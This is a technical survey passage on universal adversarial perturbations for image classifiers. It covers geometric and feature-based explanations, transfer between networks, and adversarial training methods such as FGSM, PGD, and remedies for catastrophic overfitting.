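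After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, they tested the final pattern on that network and two others. One of the others was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how the patches relate to each other.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 45.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 22.9 |

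These figures are accuracies, so the fooling rate on GoogLeNet is at least 29.2%, and at most about 59% if hardly any wrong labels became correct by accident. The gradient-based algorithm of 2016 fooled the same network on 82.0% of images with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. Wang and colleagues report a mean squared change below 50, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 2,740 at their image size.

The search seems to have reduced the pattern's size more than it increased its effect. In their illustrated run, the norm fell by more than half between the first generation and the last, while the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. The first generation consisted of random changes to a fraction of the pixels, so large random noise already caused most of the misclassifications. That may also be why the pattern hurt ResNet-50 more than the network they computed it on.

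*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also avoids backward passes, by estimating gradients from how the network's output changes when the input shifts slightly. It computes a separate pattern for each of three classes. The experiment used a small convolutional network for single-channel images, trained with defensive distillation, so it gives little indication of how the method would perform on large photographs.

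There is less evidence on newer architectures than on convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a transformer for 3D vision, cites several recent studies that found limits to using patterns designed for convolutional networks against vision transformers. The fooling rates above 90% in the comparison table may not hold for vision transformers.

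## Why one perturbation works across images and networks

A universal perturbation has to push each image across the nearby part of the decision boundary. If the boundary's direction near one image were unrelated to its direction near the others, no small pattern could do this for most images. Researchers have explained such patterns both by the shape of the boundary and by the visual features a network responds to.

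### Comparison with random noise

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated how large a pattern would need to be if the boundary had no structure in common across images. In an image with d pixel values, a random vector of norm ρ typically moves the image about ρ/√d towards any given part of the boundary. The vector therefore needs a norm of about √d·‖r‖ to cover a distance ‖r‖, or about 20,000 for most photographs on CaffeNet. Since √d is about 390 for these images, the nearest boundary is typically about 50 away.

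The universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on about 85% of validation images with a norm of 2,000, a tenth of that estimate. A random vector of the same norm fooled it on 10%. The researchers also tried a DeepFool perturbation and an FGSM perturbation for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the perturbations for all the sample images, and the average ImageNet picture. At comparable norms, all of these fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation. The weak result for the sum means that adding up the perturbations for individual images is not enough to match it.

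### Boundary normals that share a few directions

The smallest perturbation r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal near image x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled the normals for many validation images to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix N. They computed the singular values of N, which measure how much the columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

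A matrix whose rows are the perpendicular normals (1, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 1 and 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), the values are 1.4 and 0.2, because both normals lie close to a single line. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of CaffeNet's normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

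The researchers tested whether this subspace matters by drawing a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. This vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that they had not used to build the matrix.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. It assumes that every boundary is flat and 50 away from its image, and that every normal lies entirely within the 100-dimensional span. A random vector of norm 2,000 in that span typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given normal, four times the distance to the boundary. This component points away from the boundary half the time, and overall about 40% of the images would cross. But the same calculation predicts that an ordinary random vector would fool the network on almost no images, and the measured rate was 10%. Actual distances vary, and the boundaries may not be flat.

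The original algorithm does much better than 38% because it searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random. A small subspace would also explain why the algorithm needs so few images, since a small sample can reveal most of the important directions. Such a subspace may be why Zhang and colleagues could not confine a perturbation's effect to five CIFAR-100 classes by computing it on those classes alone.

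### The limits of a flat boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the argument about normals into a theorem. They measure lengths in units of the distance to the boundary and assume that this distance is the same for every image. They also assume that the boundary is roughly flat near each image and that at least a share s of each normal's length lies in a subspace of m dimensions. They then prove that there is a vector v of norm at most

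√(em) / (δs), where e ≈ 2.718

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

This is weaker than a universal perturbation because the sign can be chosen for each image. With a linear classifier and two balanced classes, one fixed pattern can change the label of only half the images, and changing the other half requires reversing the pattern's sign.

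The bound is also large. With m = 100, s = 1 and δ = 0.2, it is 82 times the distance to the boundary. For CaffeNet, that is about 4,100, twice the norm that worked in practice. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals are differences between 1,000 weight vectors, so they span at most 999 dimensions. At 999 dimensions, the bound rises to about 13,000. In deep networks, the normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes.

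Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model only partly explains the vulnerability. Their experiments with curvature are better evidence for this than the size of the theorem's bound. The bound alone does not prove it, because a perturbation smaller than the theorem guarantees may exist.

### Directions in which the boundary curves around many images

An image that moves parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call positive curvature, a sideways move in either direction reaches it. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius R with the image inside, at a distance of 1 from the nearest point. Moving at right angles to the shortest path then reaches the boundary after a distance of √(2R − 1). This is 3 when R = 5 and 5 when R = 13, so the distance is shorter when the boundary is more tightly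 curved.

Their second theorem assumes that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary has positive curvature along most directions, near almost every image. More exactly, consider the plane that contains an image's normal and a direction v from the subspace. Within that plane, the region with the image's label must fit inside a disc, and a larger constant κ means a smaller disc. The condition has to hold over a neighbourhood as large as the perturbation, so it demands more than curvature at a single point. If it fails for a share β of the directions in the subspace, there is a vector of norm at most

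√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of the images. This time the attacker adds the same vector to every image, with no choice of sign. With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 31 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 82 in the flat model. The value of κ here is only an illustration, not a measurement.

The proof shows that random vectors from the subspace succeed on average, so it also gives a way to compute universal perturbations. The researchers tried this with LeNet on CIFAR-10. They found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 training images, and at each point they computed the second derivatives of the difference between the two leading logits. They averaged these over the images and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was positively curved on average along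 random directions in the resulting subspace, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool it on most images. This roughly matched the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did much worse, so curvature adds information that the normals alone lack, at least on this small network. The experiment supports the explanation but does not show that LeNet meets every assumption of the theorem, because positive average curvature is a weaker condition than the theorem requires.

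The researchers also plotted cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary. The boundary curved strongly in the directions of patterns from the 2016 algorithm, although the algorithm does not search for curvature, and was nearly flat in random directions.

Such a subspace would explain why a network has many universal perturbations, since random vectors in it can be nearly at right angles to each other and still fool the network. The result also complicates the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, because curvature helps one perturbation work on many images, although near-linear behaviour may help an attacker find a perturbation for a single image.

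### Patterns that act as evidence for a class

The feature explanation is that a universal perturbation contains features that the network uses as evidence for a class, while the image it is added to has little more effect than noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested this by comparing the network's logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of logits rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

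They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair and classifying the sum with VGG-19. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the label of the photograph whose logits correlated better with those of the sum.

They then computed a universal perturbation that aimed at the label "sea lion". The logits of the attacked image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the original image. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the image did, but by less. With PGD perturbations made for a single image, the attacked image's logits correlated little with the perturbation's and still resembled the original image's, even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to form features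 only in combination with its image.

The main experiments used one randomly chosen photograph, with others in the supplement. The correlations are also roughly what a successful targeted attack would produce, because if a network labels both the pattern and the attacked image "sea lion", their logits are likely to be similar. A better test is whether it matters which photographs are used to compute the pattern. If they act only as noise, any varied set should work.

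Zhang and colleagues computed patterns for eight target classes using photographs from four collections. On GoogLeNet, patterns computed from ImageNet photographs gave an average of 59.9% of ImageNet test images the target label. The rates were 59.8% with MS-COCO and 58.9% with Pascal VOC, both object-detection collections, and 60.0% with Places365, a collection of scenes. Plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results. The objects in the photographs therefore hardly matter, but the background images still need some of the structure of natural images, so it is not quite accurate to call them "noise".

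Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that people can recognise some of these features too. They used ResNet-18 on ten broad classes made from ImageNet categories. When magnified, the universal patterns contained shapes such as bird heads and the outlines of cars. They also cut out 64 random patches, each 80 × 80 pixels, and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the easiest to recognise as that class. Universal patterns still had some effect after a sideways shift, whereas the success rate of perturbations made for single images fell to chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

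In the same study, Park and colleagues also found a limit to the feature explanation. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result, so that only the perturbations connected the images to their labels. On ordinary images with correct labels, the network scored 74.5% when the training perturbations were specific to each image, but only 23.2% when they were universal.

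Both results are above the chance rate of 10%, so universal patterns contain some of the information that distinguishes real classes, but much less of it. Computing each pattern on 16 images instead of one already lowered the new network's accuracy to 34.3%, but recognisable shapes appeared only at about 64 images or more. A network can therefore learn less about a class from a pattern that looks more like that class to a person. Part of the drop may come from repetition, because many training images share the same universal pattern.

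### Do the explanations conflict?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected curvature to features by finding the most curved directions for each class separately. On a CIFAR-10 network, moving almost any image along one such direction raised its score for "frog". For example, the network classified a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes as a frog. Directions with negative curvature moved images out of a class, and flat directions had almost no effect.

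The score curves had nearly the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues therefore describe the score for a class as approximately

score(x) ≈ G(a) + H(rest of x)

where a is the image's component along the chosen direction. Adding a pattern in that direction changes G and leaves H alone, whatever else the image shows. Such a pattern acts as a feature of the class. It also brings different images to the boundary in a similar way, so the two explanations can describe the same behaviour.

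Networks also use these directions to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the image components along the most curved directions, a relatively small number of directions often preserved most of the accuracy. Removing information to block attacks should therefore make a network less accurate. In one test, they shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and DeepFool's original perturbations fooled the network on only 41.7% of images. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised this to 88.3%, though their norm was still below 2% of the average image's norm.

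The curvature explanation predicts that subtracting a pattern should work about as well as adding it, and Jetley and colleagues found that both raised the target class's score. The feature explanation gives no obvious reason for this, since the negative of a sea-lion pattern need not resemble a sea lion.

The other is the 23.2% result. If universal patterns used the same directions as ordinary classification, a new network should arguably learn more from them. However, the studies may have examined different kinds of pattern. Park and colleagues' patterns visibly resembled their target classes, while Jetley and colleagues' curved directions had no clear visual connection to their classes.

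### Transfer between convolutional networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their 2016 patterns on the five networks they had not used to compute it. The table gives the fooling rates on ImageNet validation images for patterns with an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

| Pattern computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | – | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
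| CaffeNet | 74.0% | – | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | – | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | – | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | – | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | – |

The VGG-19 pattern fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, whereas the GoogLeNet pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2%. Transfer was strongest between networks with nearly the same design, with rates between 71% and 74% for VGG-16 and VGG-19 and for VGG-F and CaffeNet. The table has no baseline for random noise with the same ℓ∞ budget, so part of each rate may be due to the size of the change alone.

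Curvature explains transfer between networks if their decision boundaries curve in the same directions. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the curved subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network on CIFAR-10 and found several directions that nearly coincided. They also found that VGG-16's boundary usually had positive curvature along a direction computed on CaffeNet. These comparisons make transfer plausible, but they do not predict the transfer rate between any two particular networks.

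*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that some classes of two-layer ReLU networks have common adversarial directions, but notes that not all adversarial directions transfer. It suggests that transfer is more likely towards a classifier with a simpler boundary. The 2016 results only partly fit this. The VGG-19 pattern worked better on the much shallower CaffeNet (57.2%) than the CaffeNet pattern did on VGG-19 (39.9%). But the pattern from ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks, worked no better on CaffeNet than CaffeNet's did on ResNet-152.

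A pattern usually does not produce the same wrong label on other networks, although the feature explanation would suggest that it should. Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" pattern on each of five networks. GoogLeNet's pattern produced that label on 62.1% of images on GoogLeNet itself, but on no more than 0.34% on any other network. The VGG-19 pattern produced it on 44.5% of images on VGG-16, while the VGG-16 pattern produced it on only 13.7% on VGG-19. Between all other pairs of networks, the highest rate was 1.63%.

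The same patterns still made unrelated networks misclassify 35% to 60% of images. Zhang and colleagues describe this rate as the share of images misclassified, rather than the share whose label changed, which may inflate it. Even so, the errors transfer far better than the attacker's chosen label does, so most of a pattern's features seem to be specific to the network the attacker computed it for.

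Park and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations also transfer less well than targeted perturbations for single images. They compared only images on which each perturbation had already fooled the source network, because universal perturbations succeed less often. The single-image perturbations transferred better to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG-16 for all ten target classes.

### Vision transformers and recent encoders

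Patterns computed on convolutional networks can also affect vision transformers, but the direct evidence is limited and suggests a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues' evolutionary pattern lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by only about half as much as ResNet-50's. The curvature experiments covered only convolutional networks from 2016 or earlier, so they do not show whether transformers' decision boundaries curve in the same directions.

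Other kinds of attack also transfer less easily between transformers and convolutional networks. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) computes perturbations on several transformers at once, with a budget of 16 grey levels. Its success rate on convolutional networks was much lower than on transformers, though it still averaged 88.3%. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, attacks transferred successfully between transformers 91% to 93% of the time, and between convolutional networks 72% to 82% of the time. These results do not show how well universal perturbations would transfer, because an attack that adapts to each image has more freedom.

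Training data can matter as much as architecture. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested whether adversarial patches, visible patterns that cover part of a picture, transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The patches made one transformer miss people in 66.4% of images when it was trained on standard ImageNet, but in 40.0% when the same design was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Results also varied widely between transformers, with another, DINO, failing on 99.97% of images.

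*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies universal perturbations to CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions and also process images for some chatbots. Its experiments use nine encoders, both convolutional networks and transformers, and compare attacks designed for CLIP with older ones designed for image classifiers, including GD-UAP. The ℓ∞ budget is 12 grey levels, up from 10 in 2016, so the success rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

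## What training against each attack achieves

Adversarial training repeats two steps for each mini-batch of training images. An attack computes perturbations against the network's current weights, and the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The update changes the network, so the attack has to run again on the next mini-batch.

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass per image, and the attack adds its own passes. The table includes both.

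| Attack in the loop | Passes per image | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| FGSM | 4 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 16 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22 | 11 |
| DeepFool on ten classes, 3 steps | 32 | 16 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps with c fixed | 2,002 | 1,001 |

Most research on adversarial training uses gradient-sign attacks because of these computing demands. Even PGD requires a lot of computation on large photographs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used 53 parallel workers, including three backups.

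### FGSM training in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the FGSM version as the network's weights changed. On MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut an enlarged network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training on random noise of the same size left FGSM error almost unchanged, at 86% to 90%.

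The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 shows the effect of training against FGSM. The attack lowers f by 4ε on an image with label A, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^(4ε − f)). This loss is low only when f is well above 4ε, which training can achieve by raising f or by shrinking the weights so that the attack lowers f by less. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty fades once the classifier is confident enough.

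One of their results suggests that the 17.9% error rate was too optimistic. FGSM examples computed on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the newly trained network, more than examples computed on the trained network itself did. An attack on a network should work better with its own gradients than with another network's, so this reversal may mean that the trained network's gradients had become misleading.

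### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with half of each mini-batch replaced by attacked images. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8 grey levels, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

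Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that aims at the least likely label and so does not need the correct one. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. The researchers therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM on the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

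"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but that network leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, few enough to go unnoticed among its errors.

The use of true labels may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use them, and calls it a natural result of one-step training. Its analysis suggests that, for some small values of ε, a step along the sign of the gradient lowers the loss of a network trained this way.

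Avoiding the leak did not make the network generally robust either. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 grey levels for an undefended network and one that Kurakin and colleagues trained on the one-step, least-likely-label attack.

| Attack used in the test | Undefended | Trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |
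| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the damage from single-step attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. It gave almost no protection against attacks that take repeated steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become harder to fool with any perturbation within the budget, or its loss can become so curved that the gradient at the original image no longer points toward the harmful perturbations. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that one-step training allows the second outcome, because its objective has a global minimum at which a linear function no longer approximates the loss reliably.

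A toy example shows how this looks to the attacker. Let t be the distance, in grey levels, that an attack has moved along the FGSM direction, and let the correct label's lead over its rival be

f(t) = 0.25(t − 3)² − 0.5

The lead is 1.75 at the original image and falls at first as t grows. FGSM with a budget of 8 moves directly to t = 8, where the lead is 5.75, so the attacked image is easier to classify than the original. PGD with steps of 2 reaches t = 2, where the lead is −0.25 and the label is wrong. Training with FGSM at a budget of 8 never tests the model at t = 2.

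Real networks develop similar dips. *SORA* describes a network trained at ε = 8/255 that FGSM fooled easily at 2/255 but rarely at 6/255, which it calls epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2016, when networks trained at one value of ε became robust only to that value. To avoid this, they drew a new ε for every training image.

The change can be very sudden, and Wong, Rice and Kolter named it catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients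 went from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to see why training does not correct itself. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss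 changes so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to undo the damage. This is a better explanation of why the network fails to recover than of what first moves the weights in that direction.

A weak test can miss the collapse completely. After it, Pan's network scored 86% under three PGD steps, although ten steps broke it.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that even before the collapse, attacking a few of the training examples lowers their loss, as in the toy case. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, which trains a network to give a particular response to a hidden trigger. This comparison fits well with label leaking, where the FGSM pattern itself indicates the label.

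### The random start and its limits

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, proposed a simple remedy, which was to start each perturbation at a random point within the budget, take one signed step and clip the result. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
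|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

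"Free" training repeats each mini-batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbations. It runs for fewer epochs to make up for the repetition.

Wong and colleagues say training with the random start is as effective as PGD training, but PGD leads by 4.6 points in their table. The faster attack also accounts for only part of the speed-up. Earlier PGD training had taken 4,966 minutes, and most of the reduction to 68.8 minutes came with general training techniques, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure is for a different network.

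The remedy failed at larger perturbations and in longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the collapse after around 15,000 batches, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start only delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

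Researchers also disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gives the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every pixel moved by the full ε, which removes most of the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of that kind is not essential.

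They argued instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, the average ℓ2 length is about the same as for plain FGSM with ε = 7/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step, stopped early, reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% they got with a random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* emphasises recovery from the collapse. It trained a network with plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up with robust accuracy. Both explanations could be right, since a shorter step may delay the collapse and occasional training on a stronger attack may reverse it.

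Later methods act on the curvature, the step size or the weights:

- GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It prevented the collapse at ε = 16/255 and over 200 epochs at a smaller budget, but made training three times as slow as with FGSM. By the pass count above, that is about the cost of PGD with five steps.
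- *SORA* draws a different random step for each pixel, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed distance. It gets its warning of a collapse from gradients that training computes anyway.
- Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on a held-out set. The reset fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with a loss that keeps the logits for clean and attacked images close together.

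### PGD training

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one objective with two parts:

minimise over the weights: the mean over images of [ max loss(x + r, y), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. A weak attack underestimates the maximum loss, so training can lower the estimate without lowering the true worst-case loss.

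PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can find dips like the one in the toy example. This makes the degenerate solution harder to reach, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw the collapse with two PGD steps, at larger budgets than with FGSM.

The 2017 results for PGD training, 89.3% accuracy under PGD on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, held up better than those of most other defences. When Croce and Hein tested many published defences in 2020, standard PGD training was the most robust in ℓ∞, apart from methods that also used unlabelled images. Other defences that had been reported to beat it were less robust than their papers had stated.

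Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, slightly below the 88.5% achieved by Network in Network, an older undefended design. In Pan's experiment, clean accuracy rose by seven points as robustness collapsed, which shows how much the robustness had been reducing it.

Robustness also falls quickly as the budget grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with ten PGD steps, and its accuracy was 50.48% at ε = 8/255. When they doubled the budget for both training and testing, accuracy was 30.65%.

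By 2026, one-step training had caught up with these results on small networks. Pan's method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test than PGD alone. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above a multi-step method that takes about twice as long to train. Pan describes these results as the best only among fast methods.

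Other defended networks do considerably better. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network classified 67.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack in ℓ∞. It still misclassified about a third of the images, even though they were small and simple and the attack could change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether smaller perturbations make better training examples. They took trained networks and trained them for five more epochs, at half the earlier learning rate, on a copy of the training set perturbed with either DeepFool or FGSM. The table gives the test error on clean images.

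| Network | Before | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The improvement from 11.5% to 11.2% amounts to 30 of the 10,000 test images, which could be chance. The rise to 21.2% could not.

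Training on DeepFool examples also increased the average perturbation needed to fool the networks, by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. These measurements also came from DeepFool, so some of the gain could come from gradients becoming less useful to DeepFool rather than from decision boundaries moving further from the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the FGSM perturbations, which were several times as long as DeepFool's. A change that large can make a handwritten 1 really look like a 7 while it is still labeled 1 in training. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the networks became less robust.

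This supports their explanation, but label leaking may have contributed. The networks trained only on perturbed images, so they could have learned to rely on the FGSM pattern, which clean test images do not contain. Magnifying DeepFool's perturbations also makes their pattern easier to recognise, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two causes.

The procedure also puts FGSM at a disadvantage by departing from full adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same perturbed images for all five epochs, even as the network changed, and included no clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues kept updating their adversarial examples and gave clean images half the weight in the loss, and their error on clean digits fell. The 2015 results are therefore evidence against training on a fixed set of oversized perturbations, not evidence that DeepFool is the better attack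 for adversarial training.

### Fine-tuning on universal perturbations

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a similar defence against universal perturbations. They computed ten patterns for VGG-F and continued training it for five epochs, adding one of the patterns, chosen at random, to each image with probability one half. They scaled the pattern for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting.

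They then computed a new pattern for the retrained network, which had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new patterns, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on 76.2%. The error on clean images rose slightly.

The gain was probably so small because a network has many very different universal perturbations, and learning to resist ten leaves it vulnerable to many others. The pool was also out of date as soon as the weights changed, as in the DeepFool experiment.

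### Universal and shared adversarial training

Universal adversarial training keeps the pattern up to date by putting it inside the objective:

minimise over the weights: max over v of [ the mean over images of loss(x + v, y) ], subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

The trainer keeps one pattern v throughout training and adjusts it slightly on every mini-batch. This can add very little computation, because the same backward pass can provide the gradients for both the pattern and the weights, as in "free" training. Computing a strong pattern from scratch before every update would be impractical, since a plain version of that computation takes about 400,000 passes.

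Resisting one pattern for all images is also easier than resisting a separate perturbation for each. In the three-image example from the section on computing universal perturbations, the leads were 6 − v₁, 2 + v₁ − v₂ and 35 − v₁ − 3v₂, and the pattern (8, 10) fooled all three images within a budget of 10. Suppose training raises the second lead to 5 + v₁ − v₂. To fool image 1, v₁ must be at least 6. To fool image 2 as well, v₂ must then be at least 11, which exceeds the budget, so no pattern can fool all three images.

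An attacker who targets only image 2 can still use (−10, 10), which lowers the image's lead to −15. The starting lead would have to be above 20 to resist that attack also. A network can therefore become more resistant to universal perturbations while remaining easy to fool one image at a time.

Shared adversarial training lies between universal and single-image adversarial training. It divides each mini-batch into groups and computes one perturbation for each group. Groups of one image give ordinary PGD training, while a group as large as the mini-batch comes close to universal training. Larger groups make the training focus more on patterns that work on many images.

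### Do PGD-trained networks resist universal perturbations?

They do, as far as their robustness to single-image attacks is real. A universal pattern within the budget is one of the perturbations that a single-image attack could have chosen. If an image keeps its correct label under every perturbation within that budget, it keeps it under every universal pattern of that size too. So

fooling rate ≤ 100% − robust accuracy

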